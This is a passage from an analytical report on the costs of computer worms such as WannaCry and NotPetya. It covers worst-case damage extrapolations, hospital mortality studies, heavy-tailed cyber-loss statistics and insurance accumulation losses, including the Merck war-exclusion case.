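Estimating WannaCry's worldwide cost from the NHS's losses requires knowing what share of the damage fell on the NHS, which nobody knows. Halstead and Righetti estimate $1 billion, using assumptions they call highly subjective. They also note that if WannaCry had cost the same fraction of the world economy as of the NHS budget, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. The top of that range is too high, since the NHS was among the worst-hit organisations anywhere. Still, the same hospital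 figures can support almost any total from $1 billion to tens of billions. Two other estimates, $4 billion and $8 billion, come from the insurance analytics company Cyence, but Halstead and Righetti could not find the calculation behind either.

### What worse versions would have cost

A researcher stopped WannaCry within hours, and NotPetya did not search for victims across the open internet. Halstead and Righetti therefore ask what each worm could have cost in 2017 without these limits.

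For WannaCry, they start from 230,000 infections and $2 billion of damage. They suppose that the worm had no kill switch, that nobody had installed the patch, and that infections went on doubling every 1.2 hours, a rate that is itself in doubt. The last two columns of this table apply the logistic curve to the same case, with a vulnerable pool of 400 million machines:

| Extra hours | Infections, constant doubling | Damage | Infections, logistic growth | Damage |
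|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 million | $6 billion | 0.7 million | $6 billion |
| 6 | 8 million | $66 billion | 7 million | $64 billion |
| 10 | 78 million | $674 billion | 65 million | $565 billion |
| 13 | 444 million | $3.9 trillion | 211 million | $1.8 trillion |

With constant doubling, the damage passes $100 billion in less than seven extra hours. After 13 hours, the worm has infected more machines than were vulnerable, and the damage is nearly 5% of the world's annual output. The logistic curve keeps infections within the number of vulnerable machines and halves the damage in the last row, but it hardly changes the first six hours. So running out of machines is not enough to bring the estimate down to $100 billion.

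Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections. At the same cost per machine, these would have caused at most about $140 billion of damage. The real figure would be lower because the count includes reinfected machines more than once.

For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti apply the Ukrainian minister's figure of 0.5% of GDP to the world economy and get $408 billion. This assumes that the minister's figure is right and that the worm could have hit every country as hard as Ukraine, where a large share of businesses ran the hijacked tax program. However, they point out that NotPetya would have spread much more widely if a small change to its code had let it use EternalBlue between networks, as WannaCry did.

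Another calculation starts from a Ukrainian official's claim that NotPetya damaged 5% of the country's computers beyond repair. Halstead and Righetti apply that share to the world's 2 billion computers, which gives 100 million, and assume each would cost $500 to replace. They report a total of $25 billion, but those inputs multiply to $50 billion. Neither figure includes lost business, which was a large part of the cost at the companies NotPetya hit.

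### The Bashe scenarios

The insurance industry has produced the most detailed description of a worst case. CyRiM's *Bashe attack* (2019), which the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies produced with the insurance market Lloyd's and others, describes imaginary ransomware that arrives by email. When one employee opens it, the ransomware encrypts computers across the company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books.

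The mildest of its three scenarios, S1, involves malware that works on 43% of the world's devices. In S2 and X1 it works on 97%, and in X1 it also destroys backups. Halstead and Righetti compiled most of the details below, and inferred the number of computers in S2 and X1 themselves:

| | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Computers encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
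| Lost productivity and consumption | $50 billion | $93 billion | $112 billion |
| Clean-up | $8 billion | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| Ransoms | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Indirect losses | $26 billion | $49 billion | $60 billion |
| Total | $85 billion | $159 billion | $193 billion |

(The X1 items add up to slightly less than the total because of rounding.)

Bashe costs much less per machine than the 2017 worms, at $2,600 to $2,800 compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. At Bashe's rate, NotPetya would have cost under $2 billion and WannaCry about $640 million. One explanation is that the companies in the NotPetya study were very large, whereas many of Bashe's victims are small businesses that lose little revenue per day of closure. CyRiM gives this as one reason Europe loses less than the United States, even though the malware infects many small European firms.

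S1 also puts indirect losses to other companies at less than half the direct losses, while Crosignani and colleagues estimated that NotPetya's victims passed on four times their own losses. With that ratio, S1 would cost about $300 billion instead of $85 billion. The problems with the $7.3 billion figure make this a poor correction, but it shows how much the total depends on a ratio that nobody has measured well. CyRiM calls its scenario a stress test and says it is not a prediction.

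Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, of the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, tried a similar exercise in 2004. They imagined the worst plausible worm that could attack common Windows services and crudely calculated that it would do $50 billion of damage in the United States, or nearly $90 billion in 2026 dollars (Bekker, 2004, *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*). They wanted to judge how seriously society should take such worms and how much it should invest against them. About half of Bashe's losses fall on the United States, so a worldwide version of Weaver and Paxson's worm would probably have cost well over $100 billion.

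### Why damage does not keep pace with infections

Multiplying a cost per machine by a number of machines leaves out how the owners respond as the malware spreads. In 13 extra hours, companies on every continent would have heard of WannaCry, and many would have unplugged their networks or installed the patch. Halstead and Righetti judge that this makes damage above $200 billion less plausible. But unplugging also causes disruption. WannaCry infected 34 hospital trusts, and another 46 reported disruption because they had taken precautions or shared systems with an infected organisation.

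The cost per machine also falls as a worm spreads within a company. A company with 1,000 computers might lose $1 million for each day it is closed. If 100 infected machines are enough to close it for ten days, it loses $10 million, plus $50,000 for clean-up at $500 a machine. If the worm infects all 1,000, clean-up rises to $500,000 and the total loss to $10.5 million, which is less than 5% more for ten times as many infections. Clean-up also becomes cheaper per machine, because a method developed for the first million computers can be reused on the next hundred million.

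This also makes one of Bashe's weaker assumptions less important. CyRiM assumes the malware infects around 15% of the machines at a typical victim, whereas NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70% at the Ukrainian post office. If infecting the first 10% or so already shuts a company down, the higher figures would not add much to the cost.

But some costs should grow faster than the number of infections. Customers with many alternative suppliers escaped harm from NotPetya because those suppliers were still operating. A worm that stopped Maersk and its main competitors in the same week would leave those customers without a working supplier, and no rival would pick up the lost business. Victims would also compete for the same repair specialists and replacement computers. A cost per machine based on an attack on a few large companies could therefore underestimate the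 cost per machine of an attack on most large companies.

Halstead and Righetti estimate about $100 billion in damage for the worst versions of the 2017 worms. Two of their three extrapolations give hundreds of billions or more, but they think the falling cost per machine makes damage above $100 billion less plausible. They call this a subjective guess. They also rely on Bashe's $85 billion S1 scenario, which they consider the closest to a WannaCry without its kill switch. For an attack today, they use about $150 billion as a rough upper bound, because defences have improved. Microsoft said it knew of no Windows 10 machine that WannaCry had infected, and newer security software can detect a computer that suddenly starts scanning the network.

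A reasonable central guess is $100 billion, which is only about 0.1% of the world's annual output. Neither $100 billion nor $150 billion is a reliable ceiling. There are sound reasons to lower the extrapolations, but nobody has measured by how much, and the shortage of working alternatives is a reason to raise them. This uncertainty matters because, when losses have a heavy tail, the average loss depends largely on the ceiling.

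### Deaths during WannaCry

No comparable range exists for deaths. In the most careful study of a worm's effect on mortality, Ghafur and colleagues compared hospital trusts that WannaCry had infected with other English trusts, and the week of the attack with the rest of April to June 2017.

Infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients that week. Planned admissions fell by 9% and emergency admissions by 4%, and the trusts cancelled about 13,500 outpatient appointments. Five trusts diverted ambulances. But Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in accident and emergency departments, nationally or at the infected trusts.

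This finding is only partly reassuring, because the study would have missed an increase in deaths of up to about a third, or roughly 20 deaths across the infected trusts that week. The average trust recorded about one death in its emergency department every three days, and the margin of error at infected trusts was about 0.1 deaths a day in either direction. The study also did not count people who died later on a ward or at home. At least 139 of the cancelled appointments were urgent ones for patients with possible cancer, and any harm from the delay would have shown up months later.

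The health service was also lucky. Hutchins triggered the kill switch on the day the attack began, and uninfected hospitals took patients whom others turned away, so total activity across England hardly changed. If WannaCry had infected every trust, there would have been no uninfected hospitals to take these patients, and Ghafur and colleagues calculate that emergency departments would have seen about 21,000 fewer patients in the week.

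### Deaths from other attacks on hospitals

Later evidence links cyberattacks to deaths, though none of it comes from worms. Krebs on Security (2019) reported on a Vanderbilt University study that found more fatal heart attacks at American hospitals after data breaches. *From cyber attack to heart attack* (Shere, 2019) describes a correlation between deaths and the security measures that hospitals adopted after a breach, such as extra steps that can slow down staff. Those measures, rather than the hackers themselves, were the likely cause. The finding matters for hospital policy but shows little about what happens when the computers stop working.

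Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay, health economists at the University of Minnesota, studied ransomware attacks on hospitals in a 2023 working paper. Using records from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, they found that the number of patients fell by about a fifth in the first week of an attack. They then looked only at patients who were already in hospital when the attack began, so that diverted ambulances could not distort the comparison. About 4 in 100 of these patients died in hospital during an attack, compared with about 3 in 100 normally. They estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. This estimate leaves out patients who were not on Medicare, so the total must be higher.

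This is consistent with the English result. The American attacks often disrupted a hospital for weeks, while WannaCry stopped spreading within a day. It is also easier to track patients already on a ward than people who never reach the hospital.

Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In 2020 a woman died after ransomware at Düsseldorf's university hospital forced her ambulance to drive to another city. Prosecutors dropped the case because they concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The evidence is stronger for the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and about 1,700 procedures. A year later, King's College Hospital said that a patient had died unexpectedly during the disruption, and that a long wait for a blood test result was one of several contributing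 factors. Because the attackers hit a supplier, the harm to patients was indirect, like the harm to customers of Maersk and Merck.

Estimates of the money lost to worms can draw on company accounts, a study of supply chains and two large outbreaks. The evidence on deaths is more limited. It consists of one study of a worm, which found no increase in deaths but could have missed a modest one, and a few attacks on single hospitals or suppliers.

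Estimating the deaths from a much larger attack means extrapolating far beyond this evidence, as a crude calculation shows. About half a million people are in American hospitals on a typical day. If a worm disabled every hospital at once and killed one extra patient in 100, as ransomware seems to have done among Medicare patients, about 5,000 people would die. That rate could be too high, because Medicare patients are older and frailer than average, or far too low, because in every attack so far, other hospitals nearby were still working. The calculation also leaves out everyone who fell ill after the attack began and anyone who died because the water or power had failed. No worm has yet caused a water or power failure that could be used to estimate those deaths.

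## What loss data and insurance claims show about the tail

Too few outbreaks have reached the scale of NotPetya to show how quickly worm losses become rarer as they get larger. Researchers have instead estimated the tail exponent, alpha, from thousands of smaller cyber losses, mostly data thefts, frauds and privacy violations at single organisations. Most estimates are between about 0.4 and 1.2. An uncapped power law has an infinite mean when alpha is 1 or less, so this range doesn't settle whether the average of past losses can be used to estimate the expected loss.

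### Estimating a tail exponent

A power law usually describes only the largest losses in a dataset, so the analyst first picks a threshold u and ignores everything below it. If the losses above u follow a power law, the average of ln(x/u), the natural logarithm of each loss divided by the threshold, is close to 1/α. The Hill estimator uses this fact in reverse. For k losses above the threshold, x₁ to x_k,

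α = k / (ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(x_k/u))

Take six invented losses of $1 million, $2 million, $4 million, $8 million, $12 million and $30 million. With a threshold of $4 million, the three larger losses are 2, 3 and 7.5 times the threshold. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.69, 1.10 and 2.01, which average 1.27, so alpha is 1/1.27, or 0.79. Other thresholds give quite different answers:

| Threshold | Losses above it | Alpha |
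|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 5 | 0.50 |
| $2 million | 4 | 0.61 |
| $4 million | 3 | 0.79 |
| $8 million | 2 | 1.16 |

The same six losses imply an infinite mean under three of the thresholds and a finite one under the fourth. A low threshold biases the estimate by including ordinary losses that don't follow the power law, while a high one leaves very few losses. Analysts often plot the estimate against the threshold and look for a range where it stays level, but real data don't always have one.

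The standard error of the Hill estimate of the tail index α is roughly α/√k, where k is the number of losses above the threshold. An estimate of 0.9 therefore rules out a true value of 1, at the usual 95% level, only if k is at least about 310. Even a database of 100,000 incidents can contain fewer than 100 losses above the threshold.

Many studies fit a generalized Pareto distribution instead. It gives the chance that a loss already above the threshold exceeds it by more than y:

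P(loss > u + y, given loss > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ (sigma) sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the far end of the tail is a power law with an alpha of 1/ξ, so the mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more. If ξ is 0, the tail falls off exponentially, and if ξ is negative, losses have a maximum. Unlike the Hill estimator, which fits a power law to any data, this method can also reveal a light tail. It also has a good theoretical basis, because for most common distributions the excesses over a high enough threshold come close to this form.

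### Stolen records

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 incidents between 2000 and 2008 in which organisations, mostly American, lost personal records. Above about 70,000 records, incident sizes followed a power law with an alpha of 0.7 ± 0.1. A more flexible curve fitted no better above that threshold. The number of incidents rose steeply until July 2006, but the distribution of sizes stayed the same. It was also similar across companies, universities, government agencies and medical institutions.

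The data contain fewer incidents below 70,000 records than the power law predicts. Maillart and Sornette think this is because nobody recorded most small thefts. By one estimate, attackers had compromised 100 to 150 million computers at the time, and hardly any of the resulting thefts appear in the data.

Maillart and Sornette explain the heavy tail by the sizes of organisations, and their explanation doesn't require anything to spread from one computer to another. Organisation sizes follow a power law with an alpha of about 1, so organisations with ten times as many employees are about ten times rarer. The largest losses in the data grew roughly as the number of employees to the power 1.3, so a loss of ten times as many records requires an organisation only about six times as large. Such organisations are about six times rarer, which gives an alpha of 0.77 for losses. This assumes that a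 thief who has broken in is about as likely to take many records as a few, which Maillart and Sornette infer from their estimates.

Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest reached a different conclusion in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016). In a list of American breaches from 2005 to 2015 kept by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a non-profit, they found that breach sizes fitted a lognormal distribution and that neither the size nor the number of breaches had grown. On this view, the worst breaches are much less extreme than a power law implies.

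A lognormal and a power law are hard to tell apart over the range that most datasets cover. Suppose breach sizes are lognormal and their natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 3, which is roughly right for the upper half of the PRC list. The Hill estimator then gives an alpha of about 0.6 on the largest sixth of the breaches, 1.0 on the largest 1% and 1.2 on the largest 0.1%. A power law fitted to the largest sixth would therefore imply an infinite mean, even though the lognormal's mean is finite.

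*Cyber claim analysis using Generalized Pareto regression trees with applications to insurance* (Farkas, Lopez and Thomas, 2021) uses a later version of the PRC list, downloaded in January 2019. It fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the 1,000 largest breaches, those of more than about 28,000 records, and estimates xi at 2.16, which means an alpha of 0.46. An algorithm then split these breaches into three groups by the type of victim and the source of the report. Two groups, which together contained 82% of the breaches, had alphas of 0.70 and 0.58, and the third had an alpha of 0.31.

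Neither a lognormal nor the single power law fits the largest breaches well. Half of the 6,160 breaches with a known size involved 2,000 records or fewer, and 5% involved more than 300,000. If breach sizes followed a lognormal with that median and 95th percentile, the largest of 6,160 breaches would typically expose about 110 million records. The actual largest was Yahoo's, with 3 billion accounts, which Yahoo disclosed after the data used by Edwards and colleagues end. The lognormal gives only about a 1% chance of a breach that big. The power law predicts too many huge breaches, with about four larger than Yahoo's when there were none. A power law with a maximum size would probably fit better than either, because a limited number of people have accounts to steal.

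### Losses in dollars

Most studies of financial losses from cyber incidents use data from Advisen, which collects reports of incidents from news media, regulators and court records. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang et al., 2022) describes a version with 132,126 incidents between 2008 and 2020. Only 4,667, or 3.5%, have a known loss above zero. The average loss from a malicious data breach was $22 million and the median was $0.5 million, so a few cases account for most of the total.

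Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, used 3,792 of these losses for which they knew the company's revenue and number of employees. They concluded from Hill estimates that cyber losses generally have an infinite mean, whatever the industry or type of incident.

Eling, Ibragimov and Ning (2023), in *Time dynamics of cyber risk*, compared Advisen with the PRC list and with a database from the software company SAS, which covers only losses above $100,000. They separated malicious events, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as system errors and accidental disclosures. Their preferred method ranks the losses above the threshold by size and plots rank against size on logarithmic scales, where a power law gives a straight line with a slope of −α:

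| Database, type of event and unit | Losses in the data | Losses above the threshold | Alpha | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisen, malicious, dollars | 2,476 | 87 | 0.90 | 0.63–1.17 |
| Advisen, negligent, dollars | 357 | 34 | 0.64 | 0.33–0.94 |
| SAS, malicious, dollars | 1,451 | 67 | 0.97 | 0.64–1.29 |
| SAS, negligent, dollars | 516 | 43 | 1.15 | 0.66–1.64 |
| Advisen, malicious, accounts | 38,985 | 332 | 0.82 | 0.70–0.95 |
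| Advisen, negligent, accounts | 14,500 | 27 | 0.74 | 0.35–1.14 |
| PRC, malicious, records | 2,011 | 572 | 0.43 | 0.38–0.48 |
| PRC, negligent, records | 1,553 | 1,218 | 0.50 | 0.46–0.54 |

Eling and colleagues conclude that the mean is infinite in most cases, which is well supported for stolen records but not for dollar losses. Three of the four intervals for alpha in dollar losses include 1, and the data behind those three can't distinguish a finite mean from an infinite one. The four intervals still make a light tail very unlikely, because even the highest upper limit, 1.64, is below 2, and an uncapped power law has infinite variance at any alpha of 2 or less.

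The number of malicious incidents in the Advisen database grew exponentially over two decades, after correcting for late reporting. Half of the incidents in Advisen were added more than about a year and a half after they were first noticed, so the raw counts for recent years are always too low. There was no convincing shift towards more severe losses. The tail of dollar losses from malicious events became slightly lighter, if anything, although the tail of stolen records from negligent events became heavier after 2016.

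In at least one dataset, cybercrime complaints to France's Gendarmerie nationale, losses have a heavy tail but a finite mean. The Gendarmerie polices mostly small towns and rural areas, so many of the complaints probably come from individuals and small firms, which have less to lose. That would fit Maillart and Sornette's explanation that only large organisations can suffer the largest losses.

### Estimates that depend on a few large losses

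Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity*, applied several estimators to the same 3,792 Advisen losses, separately for each industry. For finance and insurance, one method gave an alpha of 0.11 and another gave 0.28. Neither number describes the tail, because the fits start at the industry's smallest loss, $10. With an alpha of 0.11, about 50 of the industry's 1,027 losses should have exceeded $10 trillion, but the largest was $460 million.

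Peters and colleagues' test of the largest losses is more useful. People often round totals of a billion dollars or more, and a court may award a sum that nobody ever pays in full. The researchers therefore estimated alpha again without the largest losses, using a version of the Hill estimator that corrects for the omission. In finance and in administrative services, the tail became light enough for a finite mean as soon as they left any out. In three other industries, the tail mostly remained very heavy, but this depended on how many losses they removed.

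Peters and colleagues also calculated the highest premium that a hypothetical company worth $1 billion would pay to insure a tenth of its wealth. Leaving out the largest losses cut this premium by up to 86% in finance and up to 99.6% in public administration.

If all the losses followed one power law, the corrected estimator should give about the same answer with or without the largest ones. The change in finance therefore suggests that the largest losses don't follow the same curve as the rest. They may be errors or genuine losses of a different kind, and only errors should be left out. Trimming a 2017 dataset this way would probably remove the NotPetya losses that Merck, Maersk and FedEx reported to their shareholders.

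### Estimates from insurance claims

Claims are better evidence than news reports in one respect, because an insurer has to work out what each claim is worth. But the insurer pays nothing below the policy's deductible and nothing above its limit. If a $10 million limit applied to the six invented losses, the two largest would both appear as $10 million. The Hill estimate with a $4 million threshold would then rise from 0.79 to 1.19, changing the implied mean from infinite to finite. An analyst who knows which claims reached the limit can correct for this.

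A limit also keeps the insurer's average payment finite, however heavy the tail of the underlying losses. Lopez and colleagues point out that the tail still matters, because an insurer has to know how often losses will reach the limit to choose a sensible one. If the limit is too low, customers may decide the policy isn't worth buying.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, got around the limits by counting victims instead of dollars. They used a language model to read claims from 2020 to 2024 and group those with a common cause. They found over 150 events with at least two victims each, linked to more than 5,000 claims. They checked 300 of the grouped claims by hand and found 4 errors. They gave more weight to claims from years with few claims to make the years comparable.

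A power law was a plausible fit. Events became 5 to 7 times rarer with each tenfold increase in size, giving an alpha of about 0.70 to 0.85. (As with Newman's, the exponents in their formula are one higher.) This estimate is the most relevant to worms because it counts an incident that hits many organisations as one event.

A plausible fit means only that the test did not reject a power law, and a test on about 150 events may not reject other curves either. The claims also cover only insured organisations. If the dataset included 5% of an event's victims, an event with 20 victims would produce one claim on average, and Henderson and colleagues dropped events with only one claim. The missing data mainly affects small events and shouldn't change the slope of the tail much.

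Converting victim counts to dollar losses is a bigger problem. Henderson and colleagues assume that events with more victims generally cost more, noting that all four of the period's known billion-dollar events were among the ten with the most victims. But they accept that two events with the same number of victims can differ tenfold in cost. The overlap between the two groups justifies a rough ranking, but it doesn't show that dollar losses have the same alpha as victim counts.

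Henderson and colleagues expect, from their fit, an event 100 times as large as the biggest of those five years about once in 206 years. If the biggest event in five years is a once-in-five-years event, and events 100 times as large are 25 to 49 times rarer, then one that large should occur every 125 to 245 years. But the biggest event in a five-year record could easily be one that happens every two years, or every thirty.

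One estimate puts the cost of an event 100 times as costly as the biggest of 2020 to 2024 at $100 billion to $250 billion, which implies that the biggest cost $1 billion to $2.5 billion. That seems low, because Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update in 2024 cost the largest American companies alone $5.4 billion. An event 100 times as costly as the CrowdStrike outage would cost more than $500 billion.

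### Why the estimates disagree

Publicly reported losses are a biased sample, because large losses are more likely to become public. If losses ten times as large are really 12 times rarer, alpha is about 1.1 and the mean is finite. But if the larger losses are also twice as likely to be reported, they will be only 6 times rarer in the database, and the estimated alpha will be about 0.8, which implies an infinite mean. The bias disappears only above a size at which every loss becomes public.

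In the PRC list, breaches reported in official notices under the federal health privacy law exposed 84,000 records on average, according to Farkas and colleagues, while those reported by the media exposed 16 million. The media supplied only a tenth of the breaches with a known size, but these account for 86% of all the records. A change in the mix of sources from year to year can therefore be mistaken for a change in the danger.

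Eling and colleagues tested for this kind of bias using the laws that require American organisations to disclose data breaches. If companies had previously hidden their smaller incidents, the typical incident in the data should have become smaller once a state's law took effect. They compared the six months before and after in 17 states and mostly found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring, but some states may have had as few as ten incidents in each period, so the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. The laws also cover only personal data and don't require companies to publish what a breach cost them. Only about 5% of the Advisen incidents in the study have a known dollar loss.

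Insurance studies can also be biased. The French survey in which 4 of 182 claims accounted for half the losses covers only policies sold through brokers. Lopez and colleagues note that small firms rarely use brokers, so the survey mainly describes large ones. The survey's advantage over a news database is that its compilers know exactly which companies could have appeared in it.

The number of stolen records is also a poor measure of financial loss. Some costs of a breach, such as lawyers and investigators, do not grow in proportion to the number of records. Suppose cost rises as the number of records to the power 0.75, so ten times as many records cost 5.6 times as much. The alpha for dollars is then the alpha for records divided by 0.75, and an alpha of 0.7 for records becomes 0.93 for dollars. Researchers often convert records to dollars with a 2014 formula of this kind, but Lopez and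 colleagues doubt that it is reliable, and it did not fit the very large breaches of later years. Shevchenko and colleagues found no clear relationship between the number of records and the size of the loss across industries and types of incident.

The unit explains only part of the disagreement. For malicious events in the Advisen data, alpha is only slightly lower for accounts (0.82) than for dollars (0.90). The PRC figure for malicious events is 0.43, even though it also counts records. The threshold is one likely reason. The PRC estimate uses the largest 28% of breaches and the Advisen estimate uses less than 1%, and if sizes are roughly lognormal, including more of the smaller breaches lowers alpha. For negligent events in Advisen, one rule for choosing the threshold kept 2,055 incidents and gave an alpha of 0.38, while another kept 27 and gave 0.74. But the threshold can't be the whole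 explanation, because a stricter one hardly changed the PRC estimates.

An alpha between about 0.7 and 1.2 is a reasonable summary of how much money a single organisation loses in a cyber incident. In a tail that heavy, the largest few losses dominate any total. Real losses have a ceiling, so it matters little in practice whether the true value is just above or just below 1.

### Whether self-copying causes the heavy tail

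None of these estimates is specific to worms. Advisen puts worms in the same category as other malware, break-ins and attacks that flood websites with traffic, so researchers cannot pick out worm losses by category alone. Worms are also a small part of the database. About 41% of the losses that Shevchenko and colleagues analysed came from contacting people, or publicising information about them, without permission. Eling and colleagues report that privacy cases in Advisen mainly involve two American laws, on telephone marketing and debt collection.

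Most of the studies also count losses firm by firm. In such data, NotPetya appears as separate losses at Merck, Maersk and Mondelez, when for this purpose it should count as a single event of about $10 billion. An alpha estimated from such data describes how unequal individual firms' losses are, but not how many firms one outbreak can hit, which is where self-copying should matter most.

There is good evidence that heavy tails can arise without self-copying. Negligent events involve no attacker, yet their tails are about as heavy as those of malicious events. Eling and colleagues also estimated alpha for non-cyber operational losses in the SAS database. They got 1.05 for malicious events and 1.11 for negligent ones, close to the cyber figures from the same database. Even the claims that Henderson and colleagues grouped into shared events follow this pattern. All four of the billion-dollar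 events in their data are the newest entries on Johansmeyer's list, and none was a worm.

The loss data show that cyber losses are heavy-tailed, but unequal company sizes and shared suppliers may be enough to explain this. The data don't test the separate idea that exponential growth and random stopping give worms a heavy tail of their own.

A direct test would compare worms with attacks that hit many organisations without copying themselves, such as the MOVEit theft. Researchers would have to count each outbreak as one event, measure all of them in the same unit, and include the many that died out early. They would also have to compare attacks on software with similar numbers of users, because popular software has more potential victims. If self-copying makes the tail heavier, worms should have a lower alpha than the other attacks, and alpha should be lowest for worms that spread fast relative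 to how soon they are stopped.

WannaCry and the Adylkuzz mining campaign both used the EternalBlue exploit. WannaCry copied itself, while the people behind Adylkuzz searched for victims from their own servers. Adylkuzz may have reached a similar number of victims, so self-copying may not have been necessary for an outbreak of that size. But one pair of attacks can't show which method produces more of the extreme cases.

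A proper comparison would need nearly 80 events above the threshold in each group to have a good chance of telling an alpha of 0.5 from one of 0.8. Johansmeyer's list contains 17 worms. Even if every damage figure on it were exact, an alpha estimate of 0.7 would have a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 1.0. The worms now spreading through software registries may eventually supply enough cases, since a registry can count every infected package, but researchers would still have to convert those counts into victims or dollars.

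## When one outbreak strikes many insured firms

Insurance relies on losses coming at different times, so that premiums from firms without a major loss that year pay the claims of the few that have one. It works much less well when one cause hits many customers at once, producing what insurers call an accumulation loss.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, about ten firms lose money each year. Now suppose all 1,000 firms run the same program, and the only danger is a worm that exploits a flaw in it and strikes once a century on average. Each firm still has a 1% chance of a loss, but either nobody loses anything or everybody does. In a mixed case, the worm hits half the firms, and each firm also has a 0.5% chance of an unrelated loss:

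| Firms with a loss | Independent | One shared flaw | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over many years | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Typical year | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 1-in-50 year | 17 | 0 | 11 |
| 1-in-200 year | 19 | 1,000 | about 500 |

If the insurer collects $15 million a year in premiums, it needs another $4 million to survive the 1-in-200 year with independent losses. With the shared flaw, it would look very profitable until the worm arrived, but it would need another $985 million, or 66 years of premiums, to survive such a year.

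Selling more policies helps the insurer only if firms' losses are independent. With 100,000 firms, losses in the 1-in-200 year are 8% above average if they are independent, but still 100 times the average if the firms share a flaw.

Very heavy tails can stop pooling from reducing risk even when losses have no shared cause. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved this for an idealised family of independent losses in *Sustainable Catastrophic Cyber-Risk Management in IoT Societies*. The spread of the average of n such losses is proportional to n^(1/α − 1), where a smaller α means a heavier tail. Pooling ten losses cuts the spread by about half if α is 1.5, leaves it unchanged if α is 1, and multiplies it by 2.7 if α is 0.7. Estimates of α for single firms' cyber losses fall on both sides of 1. Policy limits reduce this problem for insurers, but they don't solve the problem of a shared cause.

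### What insurers lost to NotPetya

By November 2018, Property Claim Services (PCS), a Verisk business that totals insurers' losses from disasters, had estimated that NotPetya cost insurers more than $3 billion. According to Evans (2018), in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*, roughly 90% of this fell under policies not written for cyberattacks. Insurers call such cover "silent" because the policies neither explicitly include cyberattacks nor exclude them, and so insurers had taken on most of the risk without counting it.

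WannaCry cost insurers $50–60 million, according to Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*. That is between 1% and 2% of PCS's $4 billion figure for the worm's total cost. Insurers bore about a third of the cost of NotPetya, which hit larger companies with more insurance.

Two companies accounted for more than 80% of NotPetya's insured loss, so it was less of an accumulation loss than its reputation suggests. Verisk compares the rest to the loss from a nasty hailstorm in a single state. Artemis, a trade publication, attributes about $2 billion of the insured loss to the drug maker Merck, with $250 million from its cyber policy and $1.75 billion from silent cover.

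The $1.75 billion is probably too high. It equals the combined limit of Merck's property policies, so PCS seems to have assumed that Merck would use all of it. But Merck claimed a little over $1.4 billion, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2024), and the policies paid only for losses above $150 million. Insurers' total loss from NotPetya could therefore be nearer $2.5 billion. Nobody outside the companies knows what the insurers paid, because the last settlement is confidential.

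### The Merck case and war exclusions

Merck's insurers blamed Russia for NotPetya and refused to pay, because their policies excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Merck sued in 2018. In *Merck & Co., Inc. v. ACE American Insurance Company* (2023), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey wrote that NotPetya infected about 10,000 of the company's machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes, and eventually more than 40,000.

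The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will. A trial court rejected this in December 2021, and the appeal court agreed in May 2023. New Jersey courts read exclusions narrowly and resolve doubts in the customer's favour, and the judges found that this exclusion required military action. Earlier courts had applied similar exclusions to a milk plant near Saigon that burned down when a military flare landed on it, but not to a Pan Am airliner that hijackers blew up. The trial judge also noted that insurers had known about state cyberattacks for years without changing the wording.

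Neither court decided whether Russia was responsible, and the appeal court declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover. By then, only eight insurers and $699 million of cover were still in dispute. The insurers settled with Merck in January 2024, days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024). The ruling therefore stands in New Jersey, but other states' courts don't have to follow it.

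Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had already told its members to state clearly in property policies whether they covered cyberattacks. In August 2022 it required that, starting March 31, 2023, all standalone cyber policies exclude state-backed attacks unless Lloyd's agreed otherwise. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) points out that this could put Lloyd's policies at odds with those sold elsewhere, though Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

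The required exclusion must cover state-backed attacks that significantly impair a country's ability to function or its security, but it need not cover lesser ones. NotPetya may have done that much damage to Ukraine, but most of Merck's computers were elsewhere, and Lloyd's lets each policy specify whether it covers computers outside the affected country. The policy must also set out how the insurer and the policyholder will decide who was behind an attack. The American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia for NotPetya, and a company with 40,000 disabled computers would struggle to wait that long for payment.

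Exclusions protect insurers from accumulation, but the damage is the same and the victims or their governments pay for it instead.

### The CrowdStrike outage

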